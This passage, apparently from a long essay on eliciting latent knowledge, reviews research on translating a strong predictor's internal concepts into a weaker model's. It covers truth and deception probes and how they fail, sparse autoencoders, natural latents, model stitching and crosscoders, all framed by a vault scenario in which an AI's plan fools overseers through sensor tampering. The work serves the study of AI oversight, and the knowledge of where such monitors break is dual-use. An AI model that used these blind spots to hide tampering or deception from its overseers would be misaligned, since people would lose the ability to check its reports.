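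The labels also have to be independent of the model's mistakes. De Santis and colleagues compared their concept layer with GPT-4.1's labels using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. A perfect detector scores 1, guessing scores 0.5, and a detector that reverses the categories scores near 0. The average was 0.90 for bird concepts and 0.81 for skin lesions, but only 0.67 for the worst tenth of the skin-lesion concepts. Since the labels came from another model, the researchers take high scores to show only that the concepts are consistent and learnable. Schmalwasser and colleagues add that random labelling mistakes can cancel out, but consistent ones do not. If the labeller assigns "clouds" whenever it assigns "sky", the model learns a concept that mixes the two.

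### Probes on new kinds of input

Engineers can train a probe, a small classifier of a model's activations, on familiar cases and test it on unfamiliar ones. The test shows whether the probe detects the concept or something that usually occurs with it.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, did this with eight earlier probes for truth and deception. They had three language models answer questions as ordinary assistants and as characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or an astronomer who thinks the Sun goes round the Earth. Most of the probes separated the true answers from the false ones well, but they could have done so by detecting the instruction to play a character. The researchers therefore placed both answers after the same character instruction.

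They also built tests in which truth conflicts with something that usually accompanies it. In the compliance test, for example, a model has to add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets. The correct answer, 13, breaks the formatting rule by using round brackets, while the wrong answer, 11, follows it. The table gives AUROC for three of the earlier probes and a new one on Llama 3.3 70B.

| What the probe learned from | Each answer after its own instruction | Both answers after the character instruction | Compliance test |
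|---|---|---|---|
| Statements after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Replies to the question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Simple facts, including cases where the instructions demand a wrong answer (new probe) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The earlier probes had largely learned to detect whether the model was following instructions. Von Klinski and colleagues identified this confusion and designed training data to remove it, so the new probe did better, and its perfect score on the compliance test is unsurprising. Other confusions probably remain. On another model, Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three tests of this kind but scored only 0.171 when both answers followed the character instruction.

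These results are also relevant to ARC's simplicity argument. A linear probe is about as simple as a reporter can be, and many of the probes trained on easy examples learned something other than truth. The models had between 27 and 70 billion parameters, so a much smaller predictor might behave differently.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, give some reason to prefer an early model. They trained probes on five kinds of truth, including facts about the world, logical inferences and events in fiction. Probes trained on one kind worked well on the others, but scored only about 0.55 on lies that a model told in order to agree with a user. In models that had only learned to predict text, probes trained on other kinds of truth scored 0.74 on these lies. After further training to turn the models into chat assistants, the scores fell to 0.62 for a 70-billion-parameter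 model and 0.59 for an 8-billion-parameter one. An early snapshot may therefore represent truth more uniformly, though 0.74 is still too low to rely on.

Ying and colleagues also found that a probe trained on all the kinds of truth and lying together worked well on all of them. So when a probe fails on new input, M₁ may still have the concept, and the training examples may have been too narrow for the probe to learn it.

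### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only a concept that engineers already have in mind. A sparse autoencoder is meant to list the concepts that a model uses without being told what to look for. It learns a large dictionary of directions d₁, d₂ and so on, and rewrites each set of activations x as a sum of a few of them:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

Most of the coefficients z are zero for any one input. Ideally, each direction stands for a single concept, so engineers could search the dictionary for "diamond" and "tampered camera".

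Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on artificial data with known features. They mixed 3,200 features, about 20 of them active at a time, into 100 activations. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four autoencoder designs reproduced the activations fairly well, explaining 71% of the variance. But three designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features, and the best recovered 43%. Nearly all the features they found were common ones. This is a serious weakness for the vault, because sophisticated tampering should be rare in the training videos.

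They then trained autoencoders on real language models and compared them with versions in which some parts were fixed at random values or could move only slightly from a random start. The partly random versions did almost as well on the usual tests, scoring 0.87 for how easily their features could be interpreted, against 0.90 for full training, and 0.69 for detecting known concepts, against 0.72. In the version that could move slightly, each direction could turn by up to 37 degrees, so the directions were not wholly random. Even so, a dictionary whose features seem to make sense is weak evidence that M₁ uses those concepts.

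Sparse autoencoders haven't made probes more reliable either. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared probes built on autoencoder features with ordinary methods on 113 classification tasks. Adding the autoencoder probes to a researcher's existing methods slightly worsened the results under normal conditions, and gave no overall improvement when examples were scarce or one category was rare. On eight tasks where the test inputs differed from the training inputs, for example through translation, the autoencoder probes often did worse than plain logistic regression. Engineers could still use an autoencoder to suggest candidate concepts, provided they test each one by other means.

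### Changing a concept and watching the prediction

The earlier checks can show that information about the diamond is present in M₁, but not that M₁ uses it. To find out, engineers can alter the variable and let M₁ finish its computation. De Santis and colleagues did this with a skin image that their model had wrongly classified as basal cell carcinoma, a type of skin cancer. The explanation gave most weight to "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests", which were not in the image. When they set this concept to zero, the model gave the correct diagnosis.

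A variable can fail this test even when a probe reads it well. Ying and colleagues found a direction in the activations that distinguished true from false statements across all the kinds of truth they studied. Pushing the activations along it made the model's answers slightly worse, whereas pushing them along directions specific to one kind of truth made the model more confident in correct answers. The general direction may contain information about truth that the model doesn't use to produce its answers. Such a variable would be a poor choice for M₁'s "diamond", even if a probe could read it perfectly.

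A successful edit isn't conclusive either. Korznikov and colleagues' partly random autoencoders scored 0.73 on a standard editing test, against 0.72 for fully trained ones, so engineers should compare any edit with the same edit to a random direction. They also have to choose an outcome that differs between the diamond and its lookalikes. M₁ would forecast an empty pedestal whether they set a "bright patch" variable to zero or a real "diamond" variable to "gone". It would be better to leave the picture unchanged, set the variable to "gone", and have M₁ forecast what happens when a guard opens the vault. M₁ should forecast that the guard finds nothing only if the variable represents the diamond.

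### Situations that nobody can label

These checks can provide good evidence of meaning and application. Reach is harder to test, because nobody can label the situations that matter. Schmalwasser and colleagues use a result from learning theory that limits how much worse a learned concept can do on new data:

error on new data ≤ error on old data + ½ × difference between the datasets + other terms

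The other terms depend on the number of examples and on whether any single rule could work for both datasets. Researchers can estimate the difference between the datasets by training a classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier easily distinguishes the videos that people checked from those in which a strong AI runs the vault, M₁'s good performance on the checked videos is little reason to trust it on the others.

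The two sets of videos could look identical even if M₁ is unreliable. Schmalwasser and colleagues treat the last term as negligible because they assume that the same input should be assigned the same concept in both datasets. Sensor tampering breaks this assumption, since the same video can show a real diamond in one case and hide a theft in the other.

A more direct test is to make M₁ ignorant of something that people understand. Engineers could remove every looped recording from its training videos and stage thefts behind looped recordings. The recordings would fool M₁, but the engineers would know the truth and could write "gone" into its diamond variable, as a faithful concept map would. They could then check whether the base reporter answers "gone" and whether M₁ predicts that the guard will find an empty pedestal. If this worked for many different tricks that M₁ had never encountered,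 we could reasonably expect it to work for some that people have never encountered. The evidence would be weakest for attacks like the one on the transistors, which depend on physics that is missing from every trick people could stage.

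## When the weak predictor's concepts can be found in the strong one

Even if M₁ passes every test and its diamond variable has the right meaning, the strong predictor's internal state may contain nothing that corresponds to that variable. In that case, no amount of training data will produce a faithful map, so engineers need some reason to think one exists before they try to train one.

Even if both predictors forecast accurately, the weak one's concepts may not be found in the strong one. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine popularised the problem that two models can make exactly the same testable predictions with radically different internal structures. For example, suppose two programs predict the flips of a coin. The first assumes that the coin has a fixed bias, a probability of heads that could be anything from 0 to 1, and updates its estimate after every flip. The second has no variable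 for bias. It treats each flip as a random draw from an urn that starts with one ball marked "heads" and one marked "tails" and gains a matching ball after each flip. If the first program starts by treating every bias as equally likely, the two always make the same predictions, so no experiment with the coin could tell them apart. After 600 heads in 1,000 flips, both give the next flip a 601/1,002 chance of heads.

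### Natural latents

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, a concept in one model must also be present in another. A latent variable is a quantity that a model uses to explain its observations but does not observe directly. Here, W is a latent variable of the weak predictor, such as whether the diamond is in the vault, and Z is the latent state of the strong one. The observations are split into two parts, X₁ and X₂, such as Monday's video and Tuesday's.

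Z satisfies the mediation condition if the two parts are independent given Z:

P(X₁, X₂ | Z) = P(X₁ | Z) × P(X₂ | Z)

Once we know Z, Monday's video tells us nothing more about Tuesday's. W satisfies the redundancy condition if we can work it out from either part alone:

W = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

The theorem applies when both predictors assign the same probabilities to X₁ and X₂. If Z satisfies mediation and W satisfies redundancy, W must be a function of Z.

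For any fixed value of Z, mediation makes X₁ and X₂ independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. By redundancy, they are also always equal. Two independent quantities can always be equal only if both are constant, since otherwise they would sometimes differ. Each value of Z therefore corresponds to a single value of W, and a table of these pairs is a translation.

Wentworth and Lorell call a latent variable natural if it satisfies both conditions. The temperature of a gas in a closed container is approximately natural. We would measure nearly the same temperature in any sizeable portion of the gas, and once we know the temperature, studying the molecules in one portion gives us almost no information about those in a distant one.

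They also show that redundancy is necessary if W has to be recoverable from every Z that mediates between X₁ and X₂. A strong predictor could use the whole of X₁ as its latent state, since X₁ trivially mediates between itself and X₂. W is a function of this state only if we can compute it from X₁ alone, and the same argument applies to X₂.

### The coin in numbers

Exact redundancy is very fragile. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) considers two identical copies of a random bit. If a fresh random bit replaces the second copy 1% of the time, the copies still share 0.955 bits of information, but no variable that carries any information can be worked out with certainty from each copy alone. Any practical use therefore depends on the approximate version of the theorem:

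H(W | Z) ≤ ε₁ + 2ε₂

H(W | Z) is the average uncertainty about W that remains once we know Z. It is measured in bits, and a fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty. The mediation error ε₁ is the information that X₁ still gives about X₂ when we know Z. The redundancy error ε₂ is the uncertainty about W that can remain when we see only one part.

Wentworth and Lorell apply this to a coin of unknown bias, flipped 1,000 times and then 1,000 times more. Suppose the weak predictor's concept is whether heads were in the majority in the first batch, and the strong predictor's latent state is the exact bias. The two batches are independent given the bias, so ε₁ is zero. The first batch determines the majority exactly. The second nearly always has the same majority, so seeing only the second batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits. By the theorem, the bias therefore determines the majority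 to within about 0.12 bits, and a more careful calculation halves this bound to 0.058 bits. Almost all the uncertainty comes from coins whose bias is within about 0.03 of one half. A coin with a bias of 0.6 would almost never give a majority of tails in 1,000 flips.

"Mostly heads" translates into either model, because the urn's contents after 1,000 flips show which result was in the majority. The exact bias does not translate into the urn model, because biases of 0.59 and 0.61 could both have left 601 "heads" balls in the urn.

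Longer runs don't remove this problem. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026) calculates how much a second run of rolls of a biased die reveals about the bias after a first run of equal length. Doubling the data halves the variance of the estimate, so the second run adds ½ log₂ 2, or half a bit, of information, however long the runs are. A coarse concept such as "the diamond is in the vault" should therefore translate more reliably than the diamond's exact position.

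### Predictors that disagree

The theorem requires agreement only on X₁ and X₂, so it can apply to a strong predictor and a weak one even though some of their other predictions differ. Engineers could choose X₁ and X₂ from the observations that both forecast equally well, and neighbouring predictors in a chain should share more of these than distant ones.

Two models can nearly agree in their predictions and still have very different natural latents. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) gives the example of a cable that carries a million random bits, where X₁ is the input and X₂ is the output. One model assigns almost all its probability to the cable working, and the other assigns almost all of its probability to the output being unrelated noise. Each assigns the other possibility a probability of 1 in 2⁵⁰, about one in a quadrillion. Their predictions are only about 50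 bits apart by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure, because 50 bits of evidence would be enough to move from one view to the other. But the natural latent is the whole million-bit message in the first model and is empty in the second.

Some readers replied that we shouldn't expect concepts to survive this kind of disagreement. A short paper reporting a decisive experiment can also change how researchers divide up their subject. This is a fair defence of the theory, but it doesn't help with the vault, where the camera is like the cable. M₁ may be almost certain that the picture comes from the room while the strong predictor is almost certain that it comes from a recording.

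Several weaker results still hold. A later addition to *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* constructs a latent by randomly redrawing each part of the data given the other parts. With this latent, the two models in the cable example agree to within about 100 bits on what each value of the latent implies about the data. The addition also proves that such latents transfer between models in general, but the bound on the error gets worse as the number of parts grows.

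*A robust natural latent over a mixed distribution is natural* suggests a practical check. If a latent over a weighted average of several models' predictions stays natural as the weights change, it is approximately natural for each model separately. Engineers could average the forecasts of two neighbouring predictors and look for latents of this kind. The cable's message would fail this check, because it stops being redundant as soon as the noise model gets a substantial weight.

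According to a reply in the LessWrong discussion of *Natural Latents*, another version of the theory tolerates approximate agreement. It uses Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that considers every computable hypothesis and favours those with short programs, which no real network does. *Minimal motivation of natural latents* points out that two agents could in principle settle such disagreements by experiment, because their predictions differ. Engineers can run such experiments for a looped recording, but not for a form of tampering nobody has thought of.

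### Facts that the video hides

Redundancy is a problem for the vault even if the predictors agree. Suppose that a looped recording hides a theft on both Monday and Tuesday. Both f₁ and f₂ return "present", because they use only the video. The theorem then guarantees a map that also returns "present", as a weak-model simulator would. If the strong predictor's state contains a copy of the video, the map could just run f₁ on that copy.

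Other observations might work better. Friedl and colleagues mention Neptune, which astronomers located from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. In 1846 Johann Galle saw it through a telescope, about one degree from its calculated position. Two different kinds of observation gave nearly the same answer, so a hidden fact can be approximately redundant. For the diamond, X₁ could be the result of a guard scratching the stone, and X₂ the result of weighing it.

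A participant in the *Natural Latents* discussion described how this could work without anyone making the observations. Suppose that, before seeing the vault's plan of action, both predictors expect 1% of stones to be fakes and expect the two tests to agree. The theorem then provides a table from Z to W. When the strong predictor examines the plan and works out that the thief will leave a fake, its state changes but the table does not. Engineers can therefore look up "fake" while M₁ still predicts a real diamond, as a faithful translation should allow.

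The method is much less secure when the conditions hold only approximately. If sophisticated tampering occurs in only 0.05% of cases, a table that is wrong in 0.1% of all cases could be wrong in every case of tampering. According to the reply to this suggestion, the theorem also isn't robust to small disagreements between the agents, which new information of this kind is likely to expose. M₁ must also have a variable that predicts the results of the tests, and a model trained only on video may lack one.

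### Concepts that refine, split or refer to nothing

The theorem doesn't determine what a map should output when the two predictors' concepts divide the world differently. The simplest case is refinement, in which each detailed state of the strong predictor belongs to exactly one value of the weak predictor's concept. For example, if the strong predictor tracks every molecule of a gas, the map should calculate the temperature from the molecules' states and discard the rest. The calculation may be a long list of cases. *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, an earlier essay on the translation problem, describes a hypothetical AI that classifies plants differently from people and has no category for "tree". A map could still return "tree" for each of the AI's categories that contains only trees.

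Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life* looks for a refined concept in a very simple world. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules, and a glider is a small pattern that travels across it. The rules don't mention gliders. The paper proposes finding them by searching for the reason behind a correlation in the model's output. For example, if two sensors on the grid tend to fire one after the other, the reason may be a glider that passes both.

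A concept splits when the strong predictor has two variables where the weak predictor has one. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that makes a strawberry from scratch. Every strawberry M₁ has encountered both had the structure of a strawberry and grew on a strawberry plant, so one variable could stand for both facts. The new object has the structure but did not grow on a plant. ARC does not require a reporter to say whether it is "really" a strawberry, but it would be plainly false to say that the object looks like a strawberry because someone picked it from a plant. If the AI might also have made the plant, people can ask where the plant came from, and keep asking until they reach plants that existed before the AI did anything unusual.

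A reporter could answer "unclear", but a concept map must output a number for every activation of M₁. If M₁ has separate variables for structure and origin, the map can set each correctly. If M₁ has only one variable for both, either extreme would be misleading, so the best output is an intermediate value that the base reporter interprets as uncertainty. The map's training data has no examples of this, because the two facts go together in every case that M₁ can model.

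The most awkward concepts to translate are those that refer to nothing. Christiano and colleagues imagine overseers who think that miasma, or bad air, causes flu, while their AI has a model of viruses. Ten people fall ill after a party, and miasma is the only explanation the overseers have for such a cluster. ARC would like the AI to answer that miasma was present, because something real produces these clusters and "miasma" is the overseers' word for it. If a terrorist poisoned everyone on the guest list, the overseers might again infer miasma, but the AI should answer that there was none, because the poisoning produces the same pattern only by coincidence.

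A faithful map would therefore set M₁'s miasma variable to "present" when the strong predictor represents a contagious virus and to "absent" when it represents poison. M₁ would infer "present" in both cases from the list of patients. Even the correct setting can lead to false forecasts. If M₁ predicts that incense drives miasma away, setting the variable to "present" will make M₁ forecast that incense stops the flu. Engineers should read the translated variable without trusting everything M₁ infers from it. If nothing real fills a concept's role even in ordinary cases, the only accurate output is "absent", whatever M₁ computes.

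ARC would not count a mistake about miasma as a serious counterexample, because the overseers' concept is too vague to make most answers clearly right or wrong. This excuse is less convincing for a chain, because each translated state is the input to the next map, so a vague concept in the middle might affect the answer to a clear question about the diamond later in the chain.

### Whether concepts converge

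None of this would matter much if trained predictors usually arrived at the same concepts, and Wentworth and Lorell think they largely do. Babies learn a word from a handful of examples, which would be impossible if they had to choose among everything the word could mean. *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* describes a similar puzzle, in which a customer points to an unfamiliar drink, asks for "one of those", and gets what they expected. Wentworth and Lorell also cite interpretable features in neural networks, successful attempts to merge networks, and measured similarities between separately trained networks.

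There is also theoretical support. *Elementary condensation* summarises a 2025 theory by Sam Eisenstat, under which any two agents who organise data well enough will agree on the concepts in it. *Condensation and relevance* notes that this theory, like natural latents, starts from agreement on a few variables, such as scientific instrument readings, and needs further assumptions to reach shared abstract concepts.

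The evidence is stronger for common concepts, such as drinks and dogs, than for the ones the vault needs, such as sophisticated tampering, which is rare. The evidence from interpretable features is also weaker than it looks, since Korznikov and colleagues found that partly random autoencoders produced features almost as easy to interpret as those from fully trained ones. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* says that a faithful mapping between a network's concepts and a person's might not exist, but that what researchers have seen inside networks suggests their concepts are not totally alien.

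Christiano and colleagues are less confident. They worry mainly about a messy mismatch, where one predictor's concepts are neither finer nor coarser than the other's. They think language models may already work partly in ways that have no short explanation, and may become harder to understand as they surpass people.

The theorem holds even for a messy Z, but it guarantees only the table of pairs. If Z consisted of 2,000 activations, each either on or off, the table could have 2²⁰⁰⁰ rows, a 603-digit number. A network can learn the translation only if some much shorter rule reproduces the table, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that one exists. The dispute about messy mismatches is therefore largely about how complex the translation is. One of the theory's developers wrote in the *Natural Latents* discussion that anyone currently trying to use the theory directly on language models is probably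 deeply confused.

### Proving that one model reduces to another

Physicists already know how to connect theories with different concepts. They can prove that general relativity gives almost the same results as Newtonian mechanics when gravity is weak and speeds are low. Philosophers call this intertheoretic reduction. The 2026 LessWrong post *Can ELK be brute forced* asks whether the same approach could reveal what a predictor knows, given unlimited computing power. It proposes two steps:

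1. Write down the human model of physics in a formal language.
2. Prove that the predictor's model reduces to it under normal conditions. The proof would show which of the predictor's variables correspond to which human concepts.

The post assumes that the predictor only makes predictions and never tries to mislead anyone. It also argues that there must be one canonical way to match the two models, because if several ways were equally good, human physics wouldn't be about anything in particular.

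Putting M₁ in the human's place makes the first step unnecessary, because M₁ is already a formal object whose every calculation engineers can write down. The physics example shows how a correspondence found under normal conditions could help in abnormal ones. Newtonian mechanics gets Mercury's orbit slightly wrong, but "the position of Mercury" means nearly the same thing in Newtonian mechanics and general relativity. A physicist can therefore calculate the position with general relativity and report it in Newtonian terms, and the report will be more accurate than a Newtonian forecast. A faithful concept map would make the same kind of report possible for the diamond. Other concepts match less closely. For example, whether two distant events happen at the same time depends on the observer in relativity, but not in Newtonian mechanics.

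The post lists three difficulties. The predictor might mix high-level and low-level variables, use several models of physics at once, or rely on rules of thumb instead of laws. The first is close to ARC's messy mismatch. The third may matter less, because a predictor that relies only on rules of thumb may not know the facts that would follow from the laws.

The claim that there is only one way to match the models also faces a difficulty. Under normal conditions, a simulator that reads the predicted video and reruns M₁ on it gives the same answers as a faithful translation, so proving that the answers agree would not distinguish the two. To rule out the simulator, the proof would have to show that the diamond variable plays the same part in both models' calculations, so that removing the diamond has the same consequences in each. The post doesn't specify how to state this requirement for a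 neural network, and concedes that philosophers have not fully defined reduction either.

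## Learning the map between two models' internal states

Without such a proof, engineers have to learn the correspondence from examples. The basic method takes only a few lines of code.

### The procedure

Let M₂ be the strong predictor, M₁ the weak one, and c the concept map from M₂ to M₁. The engineers do the following:

1. Run both predictors on the same inputs. In the vault, an input x is the video so far together with a planned sequence of actions.
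2. Choose a layer in each predictor and record its activations, z₂(x) and z₁(x).
3. Rescale the activations, so that those with large values don't dominate the error.
4. Train c to output z₁(x) when it receives z₂(x).
5. Measure the error on inputs that c did not see in training.

The simplest loss is the average squared error:

L(c) = average over x of ‖c(z₂(x)) − z₁(x)‖²

The double bars mean that the engineers square the difference for each of M₁'s activations and add up the results. Both predictors' weights stay fixed, and only c changes:

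```
repeat:
    x    = a random batch of training inputs
    z2   = activations of M2 at its chosen layer on x
    z1   = activations of M1 at its chosen layer on x
    loss = average squared difference between c(z2) and z1
    adjust the weights of c to lower the loss
until the error on a validation set stops falling
report the error on a separate test set
```

Researchers often report the result as the share of variance explained. A map that always outputs M₁'s average state scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1.

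Two video predictors can receive the same frames, but language models split text into tokens differently, so Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, paired activations only at points in a text where every model had just finished a token. They used this data to connect several models to one shared space. With 10,000 such points, a newly added model's translated state was closest to the right text among 3,600 candidates 99.6% of the time, compared with about 89% with 3,000 points.

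The choice of layer matters more. In *Ventriloquist LLMs*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) found that linear maps between independently trained language models failed almost entirely at early and middle layers and worked only at the last one or two. The last layers mostly encode what the model is about to output, so a map that works only there may transfer the forecast but little about the events behind it. Kim and colleagues had good results halfway through their networks, but they had first discarded the models that didn't fit. Every candidate they screened scored either above 90% or below 5%.

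Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that trying every pair of layers and keeping the best inflates similarity scores, even for unrelated networks, and that using wide layers with few examples does too. They correct for this by shuffling the pairs, so that M₂'s state on one video goes with M₁'s state on another, and repeating the whole search many times. The real score counts only if it is higher than nearly all the shuffled ones.

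### An example with numbers

Suppose M₁ has two activations. The first is 1 if the diamond is present, and the second is 1 if the lights are on. M₂ instead stores the sum and difference of these two values.

| Video | M₂'s state | M₁'s state |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond, lights on | (2, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Diamond, lights off | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| No diamond, lights on | (1, −1) | (0, 1) |

A linear map has the form c(a, b) = (pa + qb, ra + sb). The first video requires 2p = 1 and 2r = 1, so p and r are both 0.5. The second requires p + q = 1 and r + s = 0, so q is 0.5 and s is −0.5. The map is therefore

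c(a, b) = (0.5a + 0.5b, 0.5a − 0.5b)

and it gives the right answer, (0, 1), for the third video as well. To test it, the engineers use a new video with the diamond present and the lights at half strength. M₂'s state is (1.5, 0.5), which c maps to (1, 0.5). If M₁'s own state is (1, 0.6), the squared error is 0.01.

Suppose M₂ also has a third activation, which is 1 when a recording hides a theft, while the first two describe the picture. The third activation is 0 in all three training videos, so the map fits them perfectly whatever weight it puts on this activation. Common methods such as ridge regression keep weights small, so they would set this one to 0. If a thief hides the theft with a recording of the diamond with the lights on, M₂'s state is (2, 0, 1) and the map outputs (1, 1), "diamond present". A weight of −1 in the formula for the diamond would have given the correct (0, 1), but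 the training data gives no reason to choose it.

### What to match, and with what kind of map

A linear map can only take weighted sums of activations, so if it recovers the diamond variable, M₂ had already done most of the computation. But it can't compute whether exactly one of two alarms is ringing from two activations that each record one alarm. A nonlinear map can do this, and it may fit better when the predictors encode a concept differently. However, it may also compute things that M₂ never did, and a powerful enough map can match almost any pair of networks. This is a reason to try a linear map first and add complexity only if the fit is poor.

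Engineers must also decide how much of M₁'s state to match. Matching everything can hide a failure on the one variable they care about. If M₁ has 2,000 activations, rescaled to equal variance, and only one represents the diamond, a map can explain 99.95% of the variance by reproducing the other 1,999 perfectly, even if it captures nothing about the diamond. Engineers could match only the concepts they have tested, or give those concepts more weight in the loss. But in a longer chain, the next map down takes a whole state as input, so matching selected concepts is enough only at the last link before the base reporter.

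Engineers can also train the map on how well the receiving network performs its task, instead of on how closely activations match. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) calls this task loss matching and contrasts it with direct matching. In the vault, engineers could insert the translated state into M₁, let M₁ finish its forecast, and compare that forecast with the video the camera later recorded. This would reward the map for passing on information about a hidden theft whenever later footage reveals it, as when the thief's screen rips. Task loss matching takes more compute, because every training step has to run through M₁'s remaining layers, and it doesn't help with thefts that footage never reveals.

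### Stitching language models together

Joining the first layers of one network to the last layers of another through a trained map is called model stitching. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, trained linear maps in both directions between small and large models of the same family. If a and b are the small and large models' activations on the same token, U maps up and D maps down, their loss is

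L = ‖U(a) − b‖² + ‖D(b) − a‖² + α‖D(U(a)) − a‖² + α‖U(D(b)) − b‖²

where α sets how strongly training penalises errors on the round trips. They then let one model begin the computation and the other finish it, and measured the error in predicting the next token. With Gemma 2, the 9-billion-parameter model alone had a loss of 2.36 and the 2-billion-parameter model 2.52. When the large model began and the small one finished, the loss was 2.73. The combination was also worse than the small model alone in the two other families, Pythia and GPT-2, so the large model's extra ability did not show up in the forecasts.

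Reading the translated state worked better. Chen and colleagues trained a probe on the 70-million-parameter Pythia model and applied it, unchanged, to states mapped down from the 160-million-parameter one. Its average accuracy over eight classification tasks was about the same as that of a probe trained directly on the larger model. The probe corresponds to a chain's base reporter. Kim and colleagues similarly trained probes for nine properties of a text, including toxicity and sentiment, on four models with up to 4 billion parameters, then used them on a 7-billion-parameter model that was not part of the training. The average AUROC was 0.959 on the new model and 0.966 on the original four.

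Researchers can also transfer steering vectors, which are directions added to a model's activations to change its behaviour, from one model to another. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) describes mapping a vector for dogs from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model into a 9-billion-parameter one, which then began writing about dogs. Chen and colleagues transferred vectors that make a model answer in a particular language. These worked well for some languages and badly for others, and tended to work better for more common languages. They also found that features that track sentence structure transferred fairly consistently, while those that track meaning mostly transferred either well or badly. They suggest that larger models may use their extra dimensions for increasingly specific meanings, which are the most likely to be lost in transfer to a smaller model.

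A close fit doesn't guarantee that the receiving model can use the result. Zhang and Xin (2026), in *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, mapped states from a 160-million-parameter model into a 410-million-parameter one. The translated and real states had a cosine similarity of about 0.97, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The receiving model answered 8.8% of 396 reasoning questions correctly on its own, but only 0.3% when the researchers replaced its states with translated ones. Part of the problem was that the translated vectors were about eighty times too short, but correcting their length raised the score only to 0.8%, about the same as the score with a translated state from a different question.

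Kim and colleagues had far more success with larger, pre-screened models. When one model began and another finished, the combination chose the same next token as the finishing model alone in 72–88% of cases. This is good evidence that the finishing model could use the translated states. But agreement with the finishing model is the wrong measure for the vault, because the map is most valuable there when it leads M₁ to an answer M₁ would not have reached alone.

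### One dictionary for several models

Engineers could also learn one set of features for both predictors and translate through it. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once. Each feature has a direction dᵢ in M₁ and a direction eᵢ in M₂, but only one coefficient fᵢ:

z₁ ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …  and  z₂ ≈ f₁e₁ + f₂e₂ + …

To translate, engineers would compute the coefficients from z₂ and use them with M₁'s directions. An ordinary crosscoder computes its coefficients from both models together, so in a chain, M₁'s errors about a video would influence the translation. SharedSAE (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by selecting the active features from a single model in half of the training steps, so that one model is enough to compute the coefficients after training.

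Ognev and colleagues built such a dictionary for four language models of about one billion parameters from different developers. It explained 80.3% of the variance in their activations on average, compared with 83.1% for separate dictionaries. Translating through it was more accurate than the best linear map for all twelve ordered pairs of models. They could freeze the dictionary and attach a new model to it with little loss, so the existing labels applied to the new model too. But only about a tenth of the labels they tested described a feature clearly, and a shared feature often had somewhat different effects on the output of different models. They warn that their scores are averages over tokens and give little weight to rare ones.

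Crosscoders are biased toward features that both models share, because a shared feature reduces two errors at once. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, tested this on artificial data with known concepts, and every design they tried learned the shared concepts before those exclusive to one model. They therefore reserved some features for each model alone, which recovered more of the exclusive concepts but also produced more false alarms. When they used this method to compare the 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, they found a feature in Qwen3 that controls how closely the model follows the Chinese government's line on sensitive topics.

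In the vault case, M₁ may have no way to express the physics of the transistor attack, in which case no map can translate it. But if a plan strongly activates features that only M₂ has, engineers would at least know that the translation leaves something out.

### Translation without pairs

All these methods need both models to process the same inputs. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, showed that a map can do without. Their method, vec2vec, works on text embeddings, which are single vectors that summarise a passage. It receives a million embeddings from each of two models, computed from different texts. Training rewards translations that:

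- look like the target model's real embeddings to a second network, which tries to tell them apart;
- return close to where they started after a round trip;
- keep the same similarities to one another as before.

On text like the training data, the translation was usually closer to the correct embedding than to any of about 8,000 others.

Pairs are very easy to collect in the vault, so engineers don't need vec2vec to save data. It is attractive because it never receives M₁'s mistaken state as the target for a particular video. But the first of the three rewards causes a different problem. The faithful translation of a hidden theft may be a state that M₁ never reaches by itself, in which case the second network would learn to reject it as unrealistic.

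The same experiments show that a high average similarity can hide poor translations. Jha and colleagues trained the translators on search queries and Wikipedia text, then tested them on medical records. For one pair of models, Granite and GTE, the average cosine similarity fell only from 0.87 to 0.85, but the share of translations closest to the correct embedding fell from 95% to 8%. The translated vectors still pointed in roughly the right direction but had lost the detail that distinguishes one patient from another.

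### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that neural networks converge on a shared representation of reality as they grow, even if some learn from text and others from images. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis. If it is true, concept maps should become easier to find as predictors improve. They mainly measured the similarity between two models by finding an item's k nearest neighbours in each model's space and calculating the share that the two lists have in common.

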